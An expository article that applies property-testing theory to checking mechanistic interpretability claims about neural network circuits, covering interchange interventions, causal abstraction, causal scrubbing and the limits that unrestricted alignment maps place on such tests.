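# Property testing for claims about neural network mechanisms: what a few queries can verify

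## What property testing is, and what a claim about a mechanism says

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to check a global property of a very large object, usually a function, graph or long string of data, by looking at only a small part of it. The check may err with a small, known probability, and it only has to reject objects that are far from having the property.

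Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its results are often claims that part of a network, called a circuit, carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers check such a claim by running the network a limited number of times, often while altering its internals, and comparing its outputs with what the claim predicts. Researchers in property testing have studied similar problems since the 1990s, but the two fields have had little contact.

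### Deciding without reading everything

To be certain that a string of a billion bits is all zeros, a procedure has to read every bit, because a single 1 could be anywhere. Distinguishing the all-zeros string from strings with at least 1% ones takes far fewer reads if some chance of error is acceptable. Raskhodnikova's *Property Testing Tutorial* gives a simple procedure that reads 2/ε positions chosen at random, where ε is the smallest fraction of ones it is meant to detect. It rejects the string if any of those positions holds a 1 and accepts it otherwise. With ε at 1%, it reads 200 positions. It always accepts an all-zeros string, and it accepts a string with 1% ones with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. That probability is lower for strings with more ones. The number of positions doesn't depend on the string's length, so 200 would also be enough for a trillion bits.

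A *property* is a set of objects, and an object has the property if it is in the set. In this example, the property is the set whose only member is the all-zeros string. The *distance* between two strings is the share of positions at which they differ. A string is a function from positions to bits, so the distance between two functions is likewise the share of inputs on which they disagree. The distance from an object to a property is its distance to the nearest member of the set, and the object is ε-far from the property if that distance exceeds ε. A *query* reads one bit of a string or evaluates a function at one input.

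A *tester* is a randomised procedure that makes some queries and then accepts or rejects. *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) requires it to accept every object that has the property with probability at least 2/3, and to reject every ε-far object with probability at least 2/3. The 2/3 is a convention. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict shrinks the failure probability δ exponentially in the number of repetitions. The tester may accept or reject an object that lacks the property but lies within ε of it.

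The all-zeros tester has *one-sided error*, meaning it never rejects an object that has the property, so a rejection proves that the object lacks it. For some other properties, a tester that makes few queries must have *two-sided error*, meaning it can wrongly reject as well as wrongly accept. For example, to test whether more than half of the bits in a string are ones, a tester can average a random sample of the bits, of a size proportional to 1/ε², and accept if the average is above a threshold just under one half. An unlucky sample can cause either error. Goldreich notes that any tester with one-sided error for this property has to read a number of bits proportional to the length of the string.

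The majority question also shows why the gap between "has it" and "far from it" matters so much. Without the gap, a tester would have to distinguish strings in which barely more than half the bits are 1s from strings with one fewer 1. Goldreich proves that a procedure reading q of the n bits can behave differently on random strings of these two kinds with probability at most q/n, so it must read a substantial part of the string to be useful. The gap excludes these borderline cases, so a bad object has evidence against it in many places. In the all-zeros example, at least 1% of the bits in any string the tester must reject are 1s, so each randomly chosen bit has at least a 1% chance of being a 1.

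Testers also need a minimum number of queries. Raskhodnikova's argument for this, adapted to the all-zeros string, uses a string of 100 equal blocks in which one block, chosen at random, is all ones and the rest are all zeros. A tester that reads at most 33 bits misses at least 67 blocks, so it usually can't distinguish this string from the all-zeros string. By the same argument, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

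Even when there is a gap, a test can need many queries if its check is badly chosen. Call a string of bits sorted if all its zeros come before all its ones. A natural check compares random neighbours and rejects if a 1 stands directly before a 0. Raskhodnikova's counterexample is a run of ones followed by an equally long run of zeros. Half of its bits would have to change to make it sorted, yet only one pair of neighbours is out of order, and in a long string the check will almost never hit that pair. Comparing two random positions at any distance from each other works far better, because about half of all pairs in that string are out of order. Goldreich shows that for any string of bits this second check rejects with a probability of at least half the square of the distance to sortedness. With either check, a string passes all the comparisons exactly when it is sorted, but being far from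 sorted guarantees many failed comparisons only with the second.

Much of the field's early work was a search for checks of the second sort. It began with doubts about computer programs. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a lecture handout by Ronitt Rubinfeld, raises the question of why anyone should trust a program whose code is complicated and highly optimised. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Rubinfeld gave an answer for certain classes of functions. Their method, "self-testing", is a way to become convinced that a program is right on most inputs by running it on random ones and checking that its answers are consistent with each other, for instance that f(x) + f(y) equals f(x + y). *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996), by Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan, named the general idea "robust characterization" and extended it to polynomials.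 A characterisation by local conditions is robust if every function far from the property violates a substantial share of the conditions. In 1998, *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, made testing a general kind of computational problem, for graphs as well as programs. They could test, for example, whether k colours suffice to colour a graph, using a number of queries that depends on ε and not on the size of the graph.

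### What a circuit claim says

A trained neural network is similar to that untrusted program. Anyone with access can run it, but nobody wrote down how it gets its answers.

The standard small example is GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and is tiny by 2026 standards. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Like most current language models, it is a transformer. Its main *components* are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. A component's *activations* are the numbers it outputs during a run. They change with the input, whereas the *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay the same from run to run.

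Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the components as reading from and writing to a shared "residual stream". Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the initial encoding of the input, and each other term is what the attention heads or the MLP of one layer added. Because the terms are summed, an experimenter can delete or replace one of them during a run, and the later layers then compute from the altered sum.

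A *circuit* is a subset of the components, and the connections among them, that is supposedly responsible for some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed one that is still the field's standard example. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John". A simple algorithm for this is to find the names in the sentence, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement this algorithm. One group of heads detects that a name has occurred before. Another group uses that signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name. The "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The other four groups have supporting or opposing roles, and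 include two heads that push against the right answer.

The claim has two parts, that these heads are enough to produce the behaviour and that they do what the claim describes. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually count a circuit of this kind as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a dataset of examples, which mainly tests the first part. The wording of the claim also limits where a test can look for the algorithm to the components it names, which may be the wrong ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions. They warn that networks do not divide naturally into heads and neurons, since a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Property testing can help with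 validation, but it is much less useful when the network has been decomposed badly.

GPT-2 Small's behaviour does not match the three-step algorithm exactly. Wang and colleagues built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and over 100,000 of them the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its distance from the algorithm, counting only which of the two names scores higher, is therefore about 0.7%. A tester with ε set to 1% may either accept or reject a model at that distance. A test that compared the model with the algorithm on 200 random sentences, and rejected at the first mismatch, would reject it about three times in four. Someone who regards 0.7% as good enough needs a *tolerant* tester, which must accept everything within a smaller distance ε1 of the property and reject everything beyond a larger distance ε2.

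The 0.7% also depends on what counts as a right answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% accuracy for the same model on the same task. Some of the difference may come from scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and the model gave the correct one an average probability of 49%, so other words could often have been more likely than either name.

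The figure also depends on the choice of sentences. The basic definition of distance weights every input equally, but one can measure distance under any distribution, such as the one that the 15 templates generate. A *distribution-free* tester must work for every distribution, given random *samples* from it.

### Changing the network in mid-run

To show that particular heads perform particular functions, researchers deliberately change the activations and observe the output. Each such change is called an *intervention*.

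The bluntest kind is *ablation*, which removes what a component contributes. Wang and colleagues used *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences, after finding that setting the output to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average. The reference sentences had three unrelated names, because averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect. To run the circuit on its own, they ablated every attention head outside it but left the MLPs in place throughout. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the 26 heads are a circuit for the task only together with the MLPs.

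*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the value it had in a run on a different input. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. They took one head at a time and replaced what it sends directly to the output with values from the three-name sentences. For three heads, the name movers, this sharply lowered the right name's lead.

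In the same experiments, after the name movers were ablated, other heads took over a function they had not performed before. An intervention shows how the network behaves under that intervention, but the intact network may work differently.

Ablation and patching can show that a head matters without a prediction of what it should do. An *interchange intervention* tests a prediction made from the proposed algorithm. It needs an *alignment map*, which specifies which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. Suppose the claim is that certain activations hold the variable "the repeated name". We run the model on the sentence in which John gives the drink, and on the same sentence with Mary giving it. Then we run the first sentence again, replacing those activations with the ones from the second. In the algorithm, changing the repeated name from John to Mary changes the answer from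 "Mary" to "John". The swap is evidence for the claim if the model's answer also changes to "John", and evidence against it if the model still answers "Mary". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of sampled swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree. It is one of several scores researchers use to measure how faithful an explanation is.

### What a tester of networks can ask for

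In property testing the kind of query decides what a test can find out, and for networks there are three kinds worth separating.

In the classical case, which most of the theorems cover, the tester can only run the network on chosen inputs. Outsiders often have no other access to a commercial model. Running the network can refute a claim about a mechanism, since a network that gives the wrong answers is not carrying out the claimed algorithm. It can never confirm such a claim, because two networks can give the same output on every input and still work differently inside.

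Intervening on activations removes that limit. Each query is now an input paired with an intervention, and the function under test is much larger because it assigns an output to every such pair. In GPT-2 Small, one could ablate more than 10^43 subsets of heads. Size alone doesn't prevent testing, as the billion-bit string showed, but sampling these pairs requires a distribution over interventions as well as over sentences, and ordinary use of the model doesn't supply one for interventions.

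A tester may instead read the weights one at a time without running the network. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) covers this approach for simple networks that take bits as input. Czumaj and Sohler remark that the setting has received little attention because testers of functions normally look at the function's values. When the queries are weights, it is also natural to measure distance by how much of the network one would have to change.

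Anyone who relies on a claim such as the one about the 26 heads needs to know whether a modest number of these queries can check it and, if it passes, what the test guarantees about the network. Very few papers address this directly. Most of the available theorems concern abstract functions. To apply one to a transformer, we must first decide what the inputs are, how likely each one is, and when two outputs count as the same.

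## Stating "this circuit implements X" as a property

Suppose a language model gets two numbers from 10 to 99 and has to answer "yes" if the first is larger and "no" otherwise. A researcher reports that a circuit of a few attention heads compares the two numbers. Running all 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible pairs would settle whether the model compares numbers correctly, but the researcher probably meant more than that. The researcher's claim has at least five readings, which differ in which object they describe, which inputs and interventions they cover, and whether they name a function or only assert that a suitable one exists.

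### Claims about the answers

Write N(x) for the model's answer to a pair x = (a, b), and X(x) for the correct answer. An *exact-function claim* is that the two are equal:

N(x) = X(x) for every x

In practice, "every x" becomes "all but a share ε of the pairs drawn from a stated distribution D". The property is a set with a single member, X. The claim should also specify whether N is the whole model or the circuit run alone with all other heads ablated, which is how Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads. These are different functions, so a test of one doesn't settle the claim about the other.

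A *function-class claim* gives a set of functions F and asserts only that N equals one of them:

there is an f in F such that N(x) = f(x) for every x

For the comparison, F might contain every rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of the four digits and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Correct comparison is one such rule, with weights of 10 and 1 for the first number's digits, −10 and −1 for the second's, and a threshold of zero. F also contains a biased rule that answers "yes" whenever a + 3 exceeds b. A model that follows the biased rule gets 267 of the 8,100 pairs wrong, or 3.3%, so it fails the exact-function claim at ε = 1% but satisfies the function-class claim perfectly.

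In interpretability, a class claim is often about one part of a network, such as the claim that a layer applies some linear map to its input. One wrong output refutes an exact-function claim that allows no error, but refuting a class claim takes a combination of outputs that no function in the class produces, such as three values that violate f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

### Matching an algorithm's steps

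Suppose the researcher adds an account of how the circuit works. One group of heads, P, compares the tens digits and records the result T, which is "larger", "equal" or "smaller". Another group, Q, does the same for the units digits and records U. The model then answers "yes" if T is "larger", or if T is "equal" and U is "larger". Subtracting b from a and checking the sign would give the same answers on all 8,100 pairs, so the researcher can't tell the two algorithms apart by running the model normally.

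Interchange interventions can test this account. Suppose we run the model on 47 and 32 but copy in the activations that P had on 25 and 61. If the account is right, the answer changes from "yes" to "no", because T is now "smaller". Copying in Q's activations from the run on 25 and 61 instead should change nothing, since the tens digits of 47 and 32 decide the answer.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general theory of such comparisons. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Two maps connect the models. The *state map* τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The *intervention map* ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for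 every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

In other words, we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The alignment map usually determines both τ and ω, provided that it includes a rule for reading each variable's value from its activations. The map may leave some activations unassigned.

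One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is close to number comparison. A tiny network outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It computes three neurons, max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and halves their sum. They drop the third neuron, merge the first two into one variable, and then merge that variable's values until it records only whether x₁ ≥ x₂. The simplified model outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ otherwise, which is right for every input.

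They present the result as an exact abstraction, and it is correct on every ordinary run, but it fails under a swap. When the network runs on 7 and 2, its first two neurons have values 5 and 0. If those values are copied into a run on 1 and 2, the network outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4, while the same swap makes the simplified model select x₁, which is 1. The results don't match because the last merge discarded the size of the difference between the inputs, which still affects the network's output.

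### Interventions as extra inputs

Write N(x, i) for the model's answer on input x under intervention i, and A(x, i) for the algorithm's answer under the matching intervention. The *algorithm claim* is

N(x, i) = A(x, i) for every x and every i in a stated set

This is another exact-function claim, on the larger domain of all combinations of input and intervention. If we label each combination 0 when the model and the algorithm agree and 1 when they don't, the claim is that a very long string is all zeros, and the tester for that problem applies unchanged. This restatement in property-testing terms is not a published theorem, but it needs no new mathematics.

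In the comparison circuit, each of the 8,100 pairs can be run with no swap, with P or Q swapped in from any of 8,100 source pairs, or with both swapped in from two sources. That makes about 530 billion combinations. Geiger and colleagues could check every combination for a small network they built by hand. It takes four shapes, each of three kinds, and reports whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. It has 81 inputs, so a base input and two sources combine in 531,441 ways.

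Interchange intervention accuracy is one minus the distance between N and A on this enlarged domain. If the base and the source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The distance depends on how often each intervention occurs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes such evaluations as the average of a score over a stated input distribution and a stated intervention distribution, and points out that changing the intervention distribution changes the claim. A typical scheme swaps each variable of the algorithm independently with probability p. With only two variables, T and U, 81% of the tests swap nothing and only check the model's ordinary answers when p is 0.1, compared with 25% when p is 0.5.

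Uniform sampling can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the researcher chose the wrong heads for Q, and those heads do nothing. U matters only when the tens digits are equal, which happens for one pair in nine, and even then a random source changes the algorithm's answer only about half the time. Random swaps of U therefore change the algorithm's answer 5.5% of the time. If the model is otherwise correct, it agrees with the algorithm on the other 94.5% of swaps, even though the claim about Q is false. Drawing only base pairs with equal tens digits would raise the disagreement to 49.5%.

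Interchange intervention accuracy also compares only the final answers, whereas the equation for causal abstraction covers the intermediate variables too. Even a perfect score therefore does not certify causal abstraction, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. A test of the stricter claim would have both functions return T and U along with the answer. After P is swapped, for instance, Q's activations should still show the correct comparison of the units digits. The experimenter then has to read activations as well as replace them.

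### Leaving the alignment open

A researcher who says that the model "compares the tens digits first" may not have said where. The *open-alignment claim* is that a suitable place exists:

there is an alignment map m such that N_m(x, i) = A(x, i) for every x and i

N_m is the model with its interventions placed according to m. One failed swap refutes an algorithm claim that allows no errors, but it refutes the open-alignment claim only for the alignment being tested. To refute the open-alignment claim completely, a tester must rule out every permitted alignment, and there are infinitely many if a variable may correspond to any direction in activation space.

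Geiger and colleagues define abstraction for a particular pair of maps, a state map and an intervention map. An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues, fixed the state map and required only that some intervention map exist. This difference matters to a tester, although Geiger and colleagues consider it inessential, because the number of candidate maps to rule out affects how many queries the test needs. Leaving the state map open as well makes the problem worse.

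Confirming such a claim is easier than refuting it, since one good alignment is enough. *Distributed alignment search*, a method that Geiger and colleagues describe, looks for one by training a rotation of the activations until swaps in the rotated space have the effects the algorithm requires. It found such a rotation for a trained network that solves the four-shapes problem, even though the algorithm wasn't apparent from the network's weights. Once a search produces a candidate alignment, the claim becomes an ordinary algorithm claim, which can be tested with swaps the search didn't use. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed a good alignment. The permitted maps also need limits, because without them the claim may not rule anything out.

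### Nothing outside the circuit

People who call something "the circuit" for a task usually imply that the rest of the network can be ignored. Write N(x, z) for the model's answer when the components outside the circuit have the activations z. The *nothing-else claim* is

N(x, z) = N(x) for every x and every z in a stated set

The algorithm claim does not imply this, because all the other components respond as usual during swaps of P and Q. Suppose an MLP outside the circuit turns the result of the comparison into the word "yes" or "no". Every swap could give the right result, even if replacing that MLP's output with its output on another pair would often change the answer. The hand-built network for the four-shapes problem is an actual example. Every answer passes through its second layer of neurons, but the alignment assigns no variable to that layer, and the theory's intervention map does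 not intervene on unassigned neurons.

Méloux and colleagues found that this omission matters. They took ten simulated systems with known explanations, broke either the explanations or the systems, and tested how well more than thirty metrics distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. The only reliable metrics were those that used interventions, including interventions on the parts that the explanation left out.

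The set of permitted z is also part of the claim. If it contains only the average activations, the claim is about mean ablation. If it contains activations from other randomly chosen inputs, the claim is that the answer doesn't depend on any information the outside components carry about this particular input. The experimenter may take all the outside activations from one other input or each from a different input. *Causal scrubbing* notes in an appendix that these choices correspond to subtly different hypotheses. Drawing the activations separately permits strictly more swaps, so it tests a stronger claim.

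### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a single procedure that tests both the claim that a circuit implements a given algorithm and the claim that nothing else in the network contributes to the behaviour. Redwood wanted an equivalent of property-based testing, the software practice of checking a program against a stated rule on many automatically generated inputs.

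A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a correspondence between their nodes. The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. An activation that represents a variable in the algorithm may take its value from any other input on which that variable has the same value, and an activation that is unimportant under the hypothesis may take its value from any input. The procedure tests the hypothesis by making as many of these swaps as it can in a single run, working from the output back to the inputs, and then measuring how well the altered model still performs.

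For 47 and 32, T and U are both "larger", so P could get its activations from 85 and 19, where T is also "larger", and Q from 13 and 21, where U is also "larger". According to the hypothesis, P uses only the tens digits, so the units digits that feed into P would come from yet another pair. The remaining heads would get their activations from a random pair. The model should still answer "yes".

An interchange intervention tests whether an answer changes in the right way, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether it stays the same when it should. As Geiger and colleagues point out, causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to select inputs for the swaps and never intervenes on it. If P and Q did nothing, the swaps between matching inputs would do no harm. The damage would come from the other heads, because those that produce the answer would be responding to an unrelated pair.

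Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The score is the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the original model's loss (its average error score in training) and 0% is the loss with the correct labels shuffled. One claim covered which heads inform the output, and two more covered how those heads obtain their information. Adding one of the two to the first claim gave 88%, adding the other gave 84%, and combining all three gave 72%. Each added claim permits more swaps, so fewer networks satisfy the whole hypothesis. For a two-layer language model's handling of repeated text, a simple hypothesis recovered 35%, and a revised one that let information flow along more paths recovered 86%.

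A high score doesn't establish the claim about the algorithm, because the score compares average loss, not individual answers, so a hypothesis that omits a harmful mechanism can score higher than it should. Low scores have had more influence, at least on the team that developed the method. Buck Shlegeris, a member of that team, later described the method's core contribution as negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months.

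### Checking each step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the network t and its interpretation h into the same number of steps and test the steps as well as the final answer. For each step i, a map α_i reads the interpretation's symbols from the network's activations, and a map γ_i turns symbols back into activations. Write t_≤i for the network's first i steps, t_>i for the rest, h_≤i for the interpretation's first i steps, and h_i for its step i alone. Each of their four main axioms requires an equation to hold at every step, with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs x:

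- *Prefix equivalence*: α_i(t_≤i(x)) = h_≤i(α_0(x)). Run both from the start and compare their symbols after step i. For the comparison circuit, T and U as read from P and Q must match T and U as computed from the digits.
- *Component equivalence*: α_i(t_≤i(x)) = h_i(α_{i−1}(t_≤i−1(x))). Take the network's own symbols before step i, apply one step of the interpretation, and compare. The last rule of the algorithm, applied to the T and U found in the network, must give the network's answer.
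- *Prefix replaceability*: t(x) = t_>i(γ_i(h_≤i(α_0(x)))). Compute T and U from the digits, write the corresponding activations into the network, and let it finish. Its answer must not change.
- *Component replaceability*: t(x) = t_>i(γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(t_≤i−1(x))))). Replace one step of the network with one step of the interpretation and leave the steps before and after it as they are.

Once the maps are fixed, each equation is an exact-function claim about ordinary inputs. The replaceability axioms also test a nothing-else claim at the point of replacement, because γ must use only the symbols to produce everything the next step reads. Two further axioms, which Palumbo and colleagues leave for future work, concern whether a compiler could turn the interpretation back into the network's exact weights, or at least into a network of the same architecture.

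Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can add up. If each step fails component equivalence on at most a fraction ε of inputs, we can conclude only that the first i steps together fail on at most a fraction iε. With ε at 5%, this guarantees nothing after 20 steps. For replaceability, even this weak bound needs extra assumptions.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They concluded that its first block parses the formula, that 34 neurons in the second block evaluate it under different assignments of true and false, and that the last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. They tried two descriptions of the neurons. Judging only by the model's answers would have favored the simpler one, even though it predicted the neurons' activity less accurately. It got the pattern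 of active neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, against 18% for the more complex description (both upper confidence limits). But replacing the neurons' activations with its predictions changed only 0.3% of the model's answers, against 1.3% for the complex one.

The maps also affected the results. The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but wrote 2 back into the network for each active neuron. Without that amplification, the replacement changed 13.5% of answers under the simpler description and 25% under the complex one. An interpretation therefore has to specify α and γ before it can be tested.

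Palumbo and colleagues also discuss an example, originally from Scheurer and colleagues, in which a network node holds 1/x for a positive number x but the interpretation labels it as x. Neither causal scrubbing nor interchange intervention accuracy can distinguish the two hypotheses, because two inputs agree on 1/x exactly when they agree on x, so both hypotheses permit the same swaps. The four axioms can distinguish them if α and γ must be linear, but not if the maps may be arbitrary, because a map could then take the reciprocal. The axioms can also miss an error when two components do the same job, because they replace one place at a time and the second component can hide an error about the first. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a version with simultaneous replacements but say that nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its present form.

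### What each claim requires

| Claim | For the comparison circuit | Access needed | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact function | The answer is "yes" exactly when a > b | Runs on chosen or sampled inputs, plus ablation if the circuit runs alone | Equality with one known function |
| Function class | Some weighted sum of the digits and some threshold give the answers | The same | Membership in a class of functions |
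| Algorithm | Swaps of P and Q have the effects of changing T and U | Activation swaps, plus reading activations if intermediate variables count | Equality with one known function of input and intervention |
| Open alignment | Some groups of activations stand for T and U | The same, plus a search over alignments | To confirm, find an alignment and test it on new swaps; to refute, rule out every permitted alignment |
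| Nothing else | Changing the other components' activations leaves the answer alone | Replacement of activations outside the circuit | Whether a function ignores some of its inputs |

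## Checking that the claim excludes something

If every network has a property, a tester that accepts every network without running it is valid, because there is nothing it should reject. The same holds if every network is within ε of the property, as with the one-layer networks that Czumaj and Sohler study, each of which is close to one of two functions. It is therefore worth checking whether any network could fail a claim before making any queries.

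An exact-function claim rules out any network that gives wrong answers. The open-alignment claim is much more likely to rule out nothing, because it requires only that some activations somewhere stand for the algorithm's variables.

### When any alignment map will do

In its general form, an alignment map is a reversible function φ that recodes a layer's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets some of these coordinates. To swap a variable, we recode the activations from two runs, copy that variable's coordinates from one to the other, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network.

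Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ may be arbitrarily complex, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the rest of the network give it.
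- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

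The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Suppose that in the network that compares two numbers from 10 to 99, T (the comparison of the tens digits) and U (the comparison of the units digits) belong to the same layer.

1. Each of the 8,100 pairs of numbers leaves its own pattern of activations. Anyone who has the pattern can work out the pair, and therefore T and U, even if the network computes neither.
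2. There are far more real numbers than patterns, so φ can recode the patterns in such a way that every single coordinate has a different value for every pair. One coordinate is then enough to look up T, another is enough to look up U, and a spare one identifies the original pair.
3. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs, such as T's coordinate from 25 and 61 with the rest from 47 and 32. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we are still free to choose which activations φ converts it back into.
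4. The mixture determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap, which here is "no". Some activations make the network answer "no", and tiny changes to them make no difference, so there are infinitely many to choose from. We pick an unused one.

The resulting φ is a lookup table with one entry for each of the roughly 530 billion combinations of a base pair and two sources. The table contains the algorithm, and the network only has to give each input a distinct code and be able to produce either answer. Among networks that meet the first four conditions, the unrestricted claim excludes only those that get ordinary inputs wrong. An exact-function claim excludes the same networks, and testing it requires no interventions.

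The proof does not show whether training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested this with maps of increasing complexity, from the plain neurons to rotations (which distributed alignment search uses) to reversible neural networks. Their first task was a version of the four-shapes problem with vectors in place of shapes. In a small trained network, rotations did noticeably worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. Reversible networks scored close to perfect in every layer, so that difference disappeared. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

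The second task was choosing the indirect object, using open Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task, yet the complex maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, while rotations came close only once training was complete.

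The theorem doesn't cover a random network, because such a network can't solve the task. A random network could pass these tests because they relied on swaps. In the four-vector experiments, for instance, every sample swapped at least one variable, so the tests never checked the network's output without help from the map. Adding runs without swaps would catch a random network, but it wouldn't catch a trained network that gets the right answers by some other method, which is the case the theorem covers.

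Training did not always find a map that worked. One algorithm for the four-vector problem had a variable that copied the first vector, and no map scored much above 50% on it. The reversible network could fit over 99% of 1,000 training examples but no more than 55% of 1.28 million, apparently because it was too small to hold the lookup table. In the language models, the learned maps failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing an alignment on new names is therefore an easy way to catch a memorised table. New sentences with the old names are not enough, because the random models scored 100% on those.

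### What restricting the maps costs

The usual reply is that nobody should allow such maps. Sutter and colleagues partly agree, and suggest linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. They worry that without such a reason, there is no principled way to choose how to limit the maps.

A linear restriction makes the test reject some true claims. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are plainly non-linear. It also notes that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction may rule out few true claims in practice.

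The more serious problem is that linear maps can still allow too much. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no effect on anything. In a simplified version, let g be this neuron's activation, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let n be an activation that makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Now take the linear recoding

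u = g,  v = n − kg

for some large number k. If we copy u from a source run, keep the base run's v and convert back, the new value of n is

n + k(g_source − g_base)

Copying "gender" from a sentence about a woman into one about a man therefore makes the verb plural. The network appears to choose the verb's number by the subject's gender, but only the map connects the two. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a connection whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

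They found such a map for gender and verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Ordinary runs refute that claim, because the model doesn't use a plural verb just because the subject is female. The claim in their other example is harder to refute. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one. Copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates could. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated, but the simplest reading is that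 the model hardly uses the supposed carry variable to add.

A stricter rule gives each variable its own group of neurons or attention heads, with no overlap. This settles where each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match between network and algorithm doesn't do so by itself. The rule also makes the number of alignments finite. If each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads may stand for one of two variables or for neither, there are 3^144 alignments, or about 5 × 10^68. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so this rule rejects more true claims than the linear one. Plain neurons generally gave the lowest scores in the four-vector experiments, even in layers where rotations did well.

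### When several explanations pass

Even disjoint groups don't guarantee that only one explanation passes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible sub-network with everything else deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They also started from the algorithm and tried two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different placements in the network altogether.

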